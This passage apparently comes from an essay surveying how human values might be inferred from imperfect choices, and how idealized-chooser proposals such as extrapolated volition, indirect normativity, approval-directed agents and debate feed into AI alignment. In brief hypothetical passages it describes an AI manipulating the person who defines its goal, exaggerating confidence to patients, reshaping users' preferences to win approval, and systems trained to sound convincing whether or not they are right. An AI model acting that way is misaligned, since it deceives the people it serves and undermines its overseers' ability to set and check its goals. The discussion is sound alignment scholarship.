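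| Choices, plus a theory of one bias | The same person without the bias | Corrected values | The theory is accurate, and the bias is an error |
| Choices in many tasks | The learned values with a rational planner | A planner and a reward function | People are nearly rational, or plan alike in tasks where their values are known |
| Choices and expressions of regret | The person looking back | Which outcomes the person values more | Regret reflects the person's values |

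### Pharmacists and aspirin

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin online for $6.29 and 100 of its own brand for $1.99. The dose, directions and active ingredient were the same. To find out whether people who pay extra for a national brand are making a mistake, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues looked at what pharmacists buy (*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, 2015).

They used a panel of American households that scanned their shopping at home between 2004 and 2011, and surveyed the shoppers about their occupations. In one survey, they also asked for the active ingredients of five painkiller brands. The average respondent got 59% right and pharmacists got 89%. National brands made up 26% of the headache remedies the average household bought, but only 9% of those pharmacists bought.

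Pharmacists differ from other people in income and in where they shop. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore controlled for income and other demographics, and compared purchases in the same chain, market and quarter. A household whose main shopper was a pharmacist or physician was still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand.

To turn a gap in choices into an estimate of error, let t be the percentage of national-brand remedies that the average household would buy if it knew what pharmacists know. The raw gap then splits into two parts:

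$$26 - 9 = (26 - t) + (t - 9)$$

The first bracket is error and the second is a difference in taste, but the data give only their sum. Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that the true benefit of the brand is the same for informed and uninformed shoppers, which sets t at 9. On that assumption, all 17 points are error, and about two thirds of the average household's national-brand purchases are mistakes. If t were 26, none of those purchases would be mistakes. If t were 4, the error would be 22 points, which is more than the whole gap.

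In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the method assumes a rational planner for pharmacists and allows any planner for everyone else. It avoids Theorem 1 by taking ordinary shoppers' values from the pharmacists rather than trying to learn them from the shoppers' own behaviour.

Bronnenberg and colleagues have some good evidence for assuming that, when buying aspirin, pharmacists differ from other shoppers in what they know and not in what they like. If pharmacists were just thriftier, they would presumably buy store-brand salt and sugar too, but working in health care doesn't predict that. And among shoppers who knew all five ingredients and thought store brands just as safe, occupation made little difference to what they bought. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who want to save money may be the ones who read labels. Bronnenberg and colleagues also argue that any remaining difference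 in taste would make the estimate too low, since physicians probably care more than most people about the quality of medicine.

One difference could work the other way, because a familiar name may comfort somebody who knows little about drugs, and may even make the pill work better. Suppose a shopper's belief that Bayer is better gives her relief worth $6, and she pays $4.30 extra for it. She gains $1.70, which she would lose if a pharmacist corrected her. She would then buy the store brand, as the method predicts, but buying Bayer wasn't a mistake while she believed in it. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't accommodate such placebo effects. Railton's definition avoids a similar problem by asking what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want.

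The pharmacists also know which facts are relevant and how to use them to decide, and the study can't separate these skills from their knowledge of ingredients. Its idealization therefore corrects people's reasoning as well as their information, in unknown proportions.

The results for chefs are less uniform. Chefs bought 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda from store brands, compared with 60% for the average household. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef raised the chance of buying the store brand in 148 categories and lowered it in 93, and on average it cut the chance of buying a national brand by only 2%. Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that misinformation matters much less for most food. This follows if chefs and other people have the same tastes, which is more plausible for salt than for soup.

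The cafeteria director could try the same method by watching dietitians at lunch. If they took the fruit under both layouts, she would have evidence about fruit and cake that she can't get from Joe, whose choices favor neither dish. But cake and fruit differ in far more ways than two brands of aspirin do, and people who love cake may be less likely to become dietitians.

### Choices that never vary

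The director may prefer evidence about Joe himself. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose using only the consistent part of a person's behaviour. An option x is "unambiguously chosen over" an option y, written xP\*y, if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. The method uses choices from many menus in many contexts to produce a partial ranking, without correcting the person.

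Suppose the menu also includes stale cake, and Joe takes whichever dish is in front unless it is stale. Fresh cake and fruit are then both unambiguously chosen over stale cake, but neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, because he takes each on some days when both are available. The criterion therefore doesn't settle the director's question.

It can handle some other inconsistencies. Thoma's flat-hunter prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E when she compares the flats in pairs. Suppose she then has to choose among all three and picks C. Because D was available, D is no longer unambiguously chosen over C, and the circle breaks. C still ranks above E and E above D, but C and D are unranked relative to each other. Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions the relation never contains circles, so it can always serve as a standard of welfare. In this example, though, the ranking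 depends heavily on the single three-way choice. If she had picked E instead, E would have ranked above D and D above C.

Requiring unanimity also makes the criterion sensitive to occasional mistakes. Suppose somebody wants fruit but slips and takes cake 5% of the time, independently in each context. The chance of no slips in 20 contexts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So the more contexts an observer records, the less likely they are to reach a verdict.

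Bernheim and Rangel describe their criterion as the most discerning one that never overrules choice, so it can't identify a mistake that someone makes every time they face the choice. In the headache-remedy data, 16% of households that bought more than once bought only national brands. If a cheaper store brand was available each time, the national brand is better for them under this criterion, while many of the same purchases would be errors under the comparison with pharmacists.

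*Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends the criterion because it respects choice directly, without "potentially unverifiable assumptions concerning underlying objectives". This is fair, because the criterion makes no claim about what goes on in Joe's head. But someone who uses it to help Joe still assumes that what he always chooses is good for him, and his choices can't verify that either. If Joe reliably chose what he valued least, the criterion would rank his options exactly backwards.

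Bernheim and Rangel say the criterion is "not universally discerning" but can be refined in principled ways. One refinement is to discard choices made in poor conditions. Fruit wins if the director discards the days when the cake was in front, because the sight of cream clouds Joe's judgement, but cake wins if she discards the days when the fruit was in front. She may well have a good reason for discarding one set, such as evidence that Joe overlooked the fruit, but the result then depends on that reason, which has to come from outside the criterion.

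### Subtracting a known bias

When researchers know how a bias works, they may be able to measure it and correct for it. For example, doctors can ask a patient about gambles to learn how much the patient values extra years of life. In the *certainty equivalence* method, they describe a gamble and ask how many years for certain would be just as good. In the *probability equivalence* method, they fix the number of certain years and ask how likely the better outcome would have to be for the gamble to be just as good. Expected utility theory implies that the two methods agree, but patients' answers differ systematically between them.

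Suppose a patient gives immediate death a utility of 0 and 40 more years of life a utility of 1. She says that 15 years for certain are as good as an even chance of 40 years or death, which implies that 15 years have a utility of 0.5. Her doctor then asks for the lowest chance of 40 years at which she would risk death rather than take the 15 years. She says two thirds, which implies a utility of 0.67. If an operation offers a 60% chance of 40 years and a 40% chance of death, its expected utility is higher than that of 15 certain years according to her first answer, but lower according to her second.

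*Loss aversion* could explain the difference. The second question invites her to think of the 15 years as already hers, so dying counts as a loss. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, she is indifferent at the probability p where

$$p(1-u) = \lambda(1-p)u, \quad \text{so} \quad u = \frac{p}{p + \lambda(1-p)}$$

With p at two thirds and λ at 2, u comes out at 0.5, and her two answers agree.

This is a simplified version of the method Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They use prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk, to infer the patient's utilities from her answers, and expected utility theory to recommend a treatment. They propose using the corrected utilities when it isn't possible to talk through the patient's biases with her.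 In an experiment, their corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods.

That result is encouraging, particularly if the size of the correction comes from earlier studies and wasn't chosen to make these answers match, but both answers could still be wrong. A different correction could leave the 0.67 alone and raise the 0.5 to match it, perhaps on the theory that people overvalue certainty. As with the two prices for a mug, we can't tell from the agreement which answer to change. Even if loss aversion does explain the difference, the patient may think that losing years she was counting on really is worse than never having expected them. Bleichrodt and colleagues can treat loss aversion as an error only because they take expected utility theory as the standard for her decision.

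Machine learning researchers have built similar models. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference in 2015 to infer a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter might divide the value of a benefit by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose cake gives Joe 2 units of pleasure at lunch, and fruit gives him 5 units of better health two days later.

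| When Joe decides | Cake | Fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At lunch | 2 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | Cake |
| Two days before lunch | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 5/5 = 1 | Fruit |

If Joe decides in advance half the time, a machine that treats his lapses as random noise will estimate that he values the dishes about equally. A machine that accounts for hyperbolic discounting can recover the values of 2 and 5, given enough choices at different delays.

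Fitting the model still leaves open what Joe would do without the bias. If the idealized Joe doesn't discount the future at all, he takes the fruit, since its value of 5 is more than the cake's 2. But he could also discount at a steady rate, which never causes reversals. If benefits lose half their value each day, the fruit is worth 1.25 at lunchtime, and he takes the cake however far ahead he decides. Both versions of Joe are consistent over time and start from the same fitted values. The behavioural data can identify the discounting, within the assumed family of planners, but someone has to judge how much of that discounting is a mistake.

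### Learning the bias and the values together

Specifying every bias by hand would take a very long time, so some researchers tried to have the machine learn the planner too. Armstrong and Mindermann called one early attempt "a promising first try". *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, an anonymous submission to a 2019 machine-learning conference, represented the planner with many adjustable parameters, started from noisy rationality, and adapted the planner to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. It assumed that the true planner is close to noisily rational and that the machine can learn how people plan from supervised examples, in which it is given both the reward and the behaviour.

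Starting from the assumption that Joe is rational can go badly wrong. If the reward function can refer to position, a rational planner with a reward of 1 for the front item and 0 for the back item fits his lunch choices perfectly, so the machine makes no adjustment. If the reward function can refer only to the dishes, the machine has to add a position effect to the planner. Any effect larger than the difference in value between the dishes fits his choices, so the machine still can't determine which dish he prefers.

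A participant in an online discussion of value learning suggested a more formal version of the same idea. Their method would score each planner by the average reward it would earn across randomly chosen reward functions, and treat planners with higher scores as more likely. The suggestion has an evolutionary rationale, since creatures that get what they want, whatever it is, seem more likely to exist. But the rational planner scores highest, so this method, like the earlier test for planners that do much better than random, favours the account on which Joe rationally pursues frontness.

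Known rewards are more informative. Suppose the director puts coins on the counter and assumes that Joe wants more money. If he picks the front coin unless the back one is worth at least 1.5 units more, she learns the size of the position effect. She also rules out the reversed planner, which would have Joe choose the less valuable coin. She can then use the planner she inferred from the coins to interpret his lunch choices.

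She has learned only that p(R₁) = π₁ for one reward function, R₁, the one for coins. A planner that fits this could still behave in any way at all when the reward is food. She has to assume that Joe is hasty in the same way about coins and food, and that he does want the money. Both assumptions are plausible and much weaker than assuming that he plans rationally, but she couldn't have learned either from watching him.

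### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of human planning is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred values. That depends heavily on the kind of error.

Some errors are harmless. In the standard model of noisy rationality, overestimating the noise by a factor of two doubles every inferred difference in value and leaves the ranking as it was. Other errors do limited damage. From the payments Joe needed to take each dish from the back (0.5 for fruit and 2.5 for cake), the director inferred that he valued fruit more by 1. This assumed that being in front adds the same amount to either dish. If it adds b_f to fruit and b_c to cake, the true difference in value is

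$$v_f - v_c = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(b_f - b_c)$$

Her estimate is off by half the gap between the two effects. It gets the ranking wrong only if the gap is more than 2, though a much smaller gap would be enough if Joe's preference were weaker. The social security experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite gives some reason to worry about this, because it found a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine.

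Errors about time can be far worse, because they compound. Suppose someone multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.95 for each day they have to wait, and is indifferent between 1 unit today and some benefit in 30 days. That benefit is worth 1/0.95³⁰, or about 4.7 units, to them on arrival. An observer who thinks the daily factor is 0.9 will infer 1/0.9³⁰, or about 23.6 units. A helper that could provide the benefit immediately would give up 20 units of other things for it, and leave the person much worse off. For a benefit a year away, the same small mistake would inflate the estimate by a factor of hundreds of millions.

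More data of the same sort makes the observer more confident without correcting such errors. In the earlier example, the cake was in front on nine days out of ten, and the machine ignored position and inferred that Joe valued cake more by 2.2 units. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.33 after 100 lunches and about 0.03 after 10,000, so the machine becomes almost certain of a preference Joe may not have. Armstrong and Mindermann, citing earlier work on whether robots should be obedient, similarly warn that a misspecified model of a person's reward function can lead to "disastrous decisions with high confidence".

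A system that acts on its estimate could make the estimate come true. If it helped people pursue its current estimate of their reward function and trained them out of behaviour that didn't fit, their later choices would increasingly match the model.

### What people regret

Joe's regrets are a different kind of evidence because they concern how his choices turned out. An example from online writing on value learning shows what such statements add to evidence from behaviour. Someone has a 50% chance of receiving a sword and otherwise receives an iPhone, then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". Let α be how much more they value the sword than the phone. Treating the words as mere noises, let β be how much more they value saying "happy" than "unhappy" whatever the gift, with an extra γ if they got the sword and an extra δ if they got the phone. Any of these numbers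 can be negative.

The person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. The example considers only two planners, the rational one and its exact reverse. If the planner is rational, then

$$\beta + \gamma \geq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \beta + \delta \leq 0$$

and if it is reversed, both inequalities point the other way. In neither case does the behaviour tell us anything about α, because the person never chose between the gifts.

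If we add the normative assumption that expressions of regret reflect what a person values, then α must be at least 0, so the person values the sword at least as much as the phone. But the assumption doesn't show that the person plans rationally. Someone with the reversed planner could want the sword, also want to lie about it, and fail to lie.

Observing more behaviour can now help, which it couldn't before. Suppose the person can do something to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. If they raise it, they are pursuing what the assumption says they value, and a planner that reverses everything no longer fits. A planner that reverses only speech would still fit, but it is more complicated than one that reverses nothing, so a preference for simplicity now favours the latter. It does so only slightly, because "reverse speech" is one extra instruction, but this hardly matters to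 anyone choosing a present, since the person values the sword under either planner.

The assumption is only roughly right. People thank a formal relative warmly for a present they dislike, and someone who sounds unhappy about a phone may be upset about something else. Researchers can add exceptions to the assumption, but if the list becomes long and complicated, simplicity again fails to distinguish real values from noise and bias. To reduce the work, they could ask people when their own or other people's regret is likely to be sincere, and assume the answers are right. They could also look for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. Both methods still need someone to decide which signs count.

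Regret can also be sincere and uninformative. If someone regretted every choice they made, their regret would give no evidence about which option was better, and Joe, in Infante and colleagues' example, might regret either lunch. A psychologist could study how often people's regrets are stable, which would help show whose regrets to trust, but it wouldn't show that stable regret means the choice was a mistake.

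On the constitutive reading, the assumption partly defines the person's values, so the only question is whether people accept the definition. On the evidential reading, regret is a fallible sign of values that exist independently of it. On either reading, a machine would need to balance regret against other considerations. For example, if Joe says he regrets six out of ten cake lunches, two out of ten fruit lunches, and none of the days he skipped lunch, a machine that only minimized his regret would have him skip lunch.

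## Idealized choosers in proposals for aligning AI

Some researchers would rather define the machine's goal directly by the idealized chooser's wishes than use stand-ins such as regret. The machine would have to work out what those wishes are, and its estimates could improve without anyone rewriting the goal. But the designers would have to state the idealization and the rule for reading value off the chooser precisely enough for a machine to follow, which philosophers and economists rarely have to do.

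### Extrapolating humankind

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that works out a person's volition a "dynamic". The AI starts from a readout of Fred's brain, or a rough model of his mind, and adds what it knows about the world. This gives the AI more evidence than behaviour alone would, but it still needs some way to tell which parts of the model represent wishes.

"Knew more" covers cases like the diamond in box B. For "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends the phrase to include thinking smarter, as a person might if their existing mental processes had more neurons or computing power.

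In this example the person wants the banana throughout, and only the plan improves. But a week's thought might also change whether someone wants a banana, and "thought faster" gives no way to separate the two effects. Thinking faster could also magnify a bias. If Joe's thinking favours whatever is in front of him, a faster Joe may find more reasons to take it. The rest of the formula has to correct this by appealing to the person Joe wishes he were. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* similarly gives the person time to consider more arguments, as long as the arguments aren't "hacking my brain", so someone has to specify which arguments count as hacking.

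"Grown up farther together" brings in other people, because Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what Fred would become if he made his decisions alone in a padded cell. This matters most for infants. Yudkowsky worries that a six-month-old, extrapolated alone, might never come to want a human adulthood, since the push toward one comes from the parents and the genes. If the AI extrapolates everybody together, other people's wishes for the infant count too.

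### Where the wishes disagree

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and admits they are ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, such as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person, who might agree at once, need years of education first, or find the wish incomprehensible.

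The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and have little spread or muddle. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if each person's preference had a weight from 0 to 1, averaging 0.1 for the 60% and 0.7 for the 10%, the minority would win by 7 to 6.

This is one place where a standard of rationality enters. If Joe's extrapolated self still wanted whichever dish was in front of him, his wishes about lunch would probably be treated as muddled and given less weight, while a dogmatic dieter's would be given full weight. If Joe's wishes shift because he cares about several things and has no fixed way to balance them, he loses influence without having made a mistake.

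Yudkowsky also makes it easier for extrapolated wishes to stop something than to start it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but he doesn't think it should urge them to fill their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

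That is a good response to the many possible idealized Joes, because it lets the AI decline to choose between them. But the AI calculates spread using the dynamic its programmers gave it. Low spread means that this dynamic gives a stable answer, and a different dynamic might give an equally stable but contradictory answer.

Yudkowsky replies that the programmers' version is only an *initial* dynamic. Its first task is to work out what dynamic people would want and then to replace itself, perhaps with something that doesn't extrapolate anyone's wishes. The programmers' definition therefore has to be satisfactory, but not perfect. He concedes that different satisfactory definitions might lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard. The AI could check whether one stood out. If none did, he would judge them by their results and accept any that made the world a nice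 place to live.

The plan for self-replacement also conflicts with the cautious rules. Two days after Yudkowsky wrote them, he decided that requiring so much agreement might make the programmers' first draft too hard to replace, and he made the rules optional. He was also unsure whether anyone should inspect the outcome in advance. A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, could look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But he thought many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some of its moral progress. A judge with today's values could veto a similar improvement.

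### A person with centuries to think

EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes a broader family of proposals that specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offers a precise version that replaces the rational agent with an ordinary person who has a great deal of time.

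*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post, summarizes the proposal in two steps. The designers make a mathematical model h of one human brain, then specify an environment e in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's utility function U is whatever utility function the person comes up with:

$$U = h(e)$$

This defines U even if nobody runs the model, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is definite even though nobody could count them. The hope is that the AI can at least approximate U.

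The proposal needs no theory of human error, for the same reason that simulating Joe's week of tasting didn't. Christiano's definition never splits a person's policy into values and a planner, so if Joe is the person in the model, designers who disagree about his values and planner still predict the same pages at the end of his reflection.

The designers still have to predict Joe. They could use the simplest model that fits his recorded responses, but a model that fits a few weeks of records may not stay accurate for centuries. If it mispredicted his response on one day in a thousand, it would be wrong on about 73 days in 200 years. Most of these errors might be harmless, but a few might not be, because the order in which people meet arguments can change their conclusions.

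Joe is idealized only through his environment. Somebody has to choose his books, his companions and his deadline, and nothing corrects his haste except a quiet room. An altruist writes down an egoist's values if the library includes Carlsmith's novel, but not otherwise. Online critics have worried that social pressure could go wrong in the simulated community, or that the person could become twisted in unforeseen ways. Some conclude that we should settle questions of value now, before our values change, and leave the technical problems to our simulated successors.

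The read-off rule is to take the final pages literally, and this step relies on the person's rationality. The writer has to be willing to report their values and able to express them as a utility function, which gives every possible world a number. Someone who had reflected for centuries and still couldn't rank three flats would have to make up the missing numbers. And if Joe thought that high numbers meant bad outcomes, his U would rank the worst outcomes highest.

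A stranger worry is that the AI might influence its own goal. If the writer knows that a powerful AI will maximize whatever they write, they may reason about what that AI would do, and the AI might exploit this to get a U that is easy to maximize. One reply is that the AI can't influence a person in this way if they pay no attention to it, so designers have another condition to build into the environment.

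Christiano claimed only that the proposal met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any caveats. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The proposal also allows for some repair, since a writer who found the library inadequate could define U as whatever a second person would write in a better one. This helps with flaws the writer can still notice.

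### Many short judgements

Nobody can give a real person centuries to think, so a later idea was to build up to long reflection from judgements people can make. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI, Arthur, that acts on the ratings of an overseer, Hugh. The ratings can be those Hugh *would* give if he had powerful computers, hindsight, many assistants and a very long time. Designers can add these advantages gradually. Arthur might advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, or become the overseer of a more powerful successor.

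To see how short judgements could add up, suppose Hugh has an hour and ten assistants, each of whom also has an hour and ten assistants, and so on through four layers of assistants. Together they can spend 11,111 hours on a question, more than five years of full-time work, though nobody works for more than an hour.

The proposal idealizes Hugh, the human rater, by giving him assistance, and the AI then does whatever he rates highest. According to Arbital, this should in most situations capture the benefits of pursuing a goal, while being easier to define and more robust to errors. Because Hugh only has to rate actions, he may never need to assign a number to every possible world. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* leaves open whether a system built around scores for actions could replace one that maximizes the expected utility of worlds.

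The method assumes that Hugh combines his assistants' reports sensibly, and that the question can be split into hour-long pieces. Checking a long calculation is easy to split up, but deciding whether to leave a religious order may be harder to split up, because the decision may depend on how everything looks to one person at once.

*Debate* is another way to assist a judge. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person picks the winner. The method is meant to help the person recognize flaws they couldn't have found alone, by having each system point out flaws in the other's argument. This seems most promising when the debaters can refer to something the judge can check. On a question of values, the judge may have only their own reactions to rely on, and the order of the speeches could affect those, as the order of scenarios affected professional philosophers.

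Assisted judges also face a problem that already affects human raters. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters who lack expertise judge answers by their fluency, confidence, length and surface plausibility. Systems trained on such ratings become convincing whether or not they are right. An assistant trained this way could make Hugh more confident in his ratings without improving them.

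### Written principles and model judges

Most work on today's language models is less explicit about whose judgement counts. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started with four influential papers, found 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and selected 94 on value alignment for close reading. Most of the 94 didn't define values and used preferences instead. Three of the four starting papers focus on human feedback or human preferences, so the sample probably leaned that way. Smart and colleagues also found that many researchers used language models in place of human raters, so they added a question about whether each paper had consulted any people.

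Developers also write principles down. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call this approach "values-as-text" in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Their examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training models on written principles. They object that such text doesn't commit to any account of what values are or how they fit together, so developers have to rely on the model's ability to interpret it. They expect vague principles to fail in new situations and need constant patching. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

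A document could avoid some of this by including an instruction to do what users would endorse on reflection. But unless it also described the reflection, the model would have to supply both the idealization and the read-off rule. An advantage of written principles is that anyone can read and criticize them. Kazeev and Phan similarly say that explicit methods can be easier to contest than the norms hidden in human ratings.

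A researcher could also ask a language model what Joe would think after a month's reflection. To test the answer, they would need to record Joe's present view, give him the month, and check whether the model predicted his new view better than guessing that he wouldn't change his mind. A model that passed this test with many people would be useful, but it would have predicted only the effects of a month spent in one particular way. Someone would still have to defend the choice of that way, as they would have to defend Christiano's library.

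### A floor beneath people's wishes

Kazeev and Phan would limit what an AI does for people, even if their wishes had been carefully idealized. Their AI aims at competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, but it must be factually accurate, honest and lawful. It can't break these constraints to get a better result, and it declines a request if that is the only way to comply with them. Above this "floor", it can adapt to people's different customs and values.

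Their evidence that the floor is necessary varies in strength. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said it was common to get a job through personal connections. This shows that they have noticed the practice, but they may well resent it. The stronger evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable.

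They argue that Yudkowsky's formula presupposes half of the floor, because "knew more" and "thought faster" assume accuracy and competence. A designer can require both directly and test for them today, for instance with forecasting scores, without first solving the problem of extrapolation.

This seems right about accuracy. We can check whether a machine predicts rain correctly without knowing whether Ann minds getting wet. Competence is harder to separate from values, because it is always competence at something. Kazeev and Phan accept this, so they let the user's goal determine how success is measured and treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate matter of values. A test could therefore show that a diet made Joe healthier, but not that he cared more about health than about cake. Their argument supports the suspicion that extrapolation assumes something like a rational planner,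 but it doesn't help us find the reward function.

The two proposals differ most over honesty. Overstating confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it, so an AI that cared only about outcomes would learn to exaggerate. An AI that followed extrapolated wishes would also exaggerate if it concluded that idealized people would approve. The floor forbids exaggeration even if they would. A defender of extrapolation could ask what justifies overruling people who really would approve after full reflection, and could add that an AI should be slow to trust its own prediction that they would.

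In 2004, Yudkowsky complained about people who had "Four Great Moral Principles" for AI and never asked what would happen if they had got them wrong. Kazeev and Phan's answer is to publish each version of the floor with its rationale and let affected communities challenge it. They also defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, and they recommend research on systems that learn what people would prefer given accurate information about consequences. This defense and the recommended research both appeal to an idealized chooser, though the floor restricts what that chooser can ask for.

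### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role instead of with preferences. Everyone with a stake in that role would negotiate the standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would try to be a good assistant. Under this approach, a machine that ran Joe's cafeteria might have to label the ingredients and vary the display, which it could do without knowing whether Joe valued cake or fruit more.

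They also deny that rational agents need a single consistent ranking of everything. Designers could build systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't form a utility function, so Christiano's writer wouldn't have to make up numbers. When a machine does need to infer values from behaviour, they suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. This assumption narrows the range of possible planners and is better motivated than most normative assumptions.

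When actual people negotiate standards for AI systems, the result may reflect their ignorance or unequal power. Kazeev and Phan also object that people with harmful values could agree on harmful standards. If the right standards are instead those people would agree to if they were informed and fair-minded, someone has to idealize the negotiators. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they want many systems with different standards, so a bad agreement about one role needn't affect the others.

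Edelman and colleagues argue that a preference ordering can't show what counts as "full information", so anyone who corrects preferences has to bring in standards from elsewhere. They propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, and so exclude addictions and passing fads. But they distinguish real changes of values from the effects of manipulation by asking whether the person would endorse the change after further reflection. This brings back the idealized chooser, but only to judge particular changes. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

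### Preferences that the machine helps to make

The proposals so far mostly treat a person's reflective wishes as something to discover. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly construct their preferences as they act, choose and answer questions. After making a choice, for instance, people often come to value the option they took more highly, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. In Kanwal and Tran's model, the world x, a person's preferences θ and their beliefs b all change together, in response to the machine's action a and the way m in which it presents things:

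$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

A machine that wants people's approval can therefore get it by changing θ. Kanwal and Tran respond with constraints on how the machine may influence people. One of these, "reflective endorsement", looks back on the whole course of events τ from the person's final preferences θ_T, and allows only a small amount of dissatisfaction D:

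$$D(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

The idealized chooser is now just the person at the end, judging with the benefit of experience. But the machine has helped shape that person, so if it turned Joe into a contented cake addict, he would approve of the change in hindsight.

Another constraint limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and deeper values. Joe could satisfy this constraint, as he could satisfy structural rationality, by ceasing to care about his health. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs accurate, and Joe's protection would have to come from these limits. To apply them, designers would have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

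It is hard to avoid that decision by being cautious. Kanwal and Tran discuss a test from Micah Carroll and colleagues that permits a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every reward function. Inaction always passes, so a machine that followed the test might often do nothing. Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence is unavoidable and that designers should try to govern it.

Yudkowsky's notion of spread offers a partial defence of extrapolation. If different experiences would lead Joe to want different things, his spread is high, and the AI should leave his options open until he decides. That is easier for an AI that can stay in the background than for one that talks to Joe every day, because the latter has to mention either the cake or the fruit first, and the order could influence his choice.
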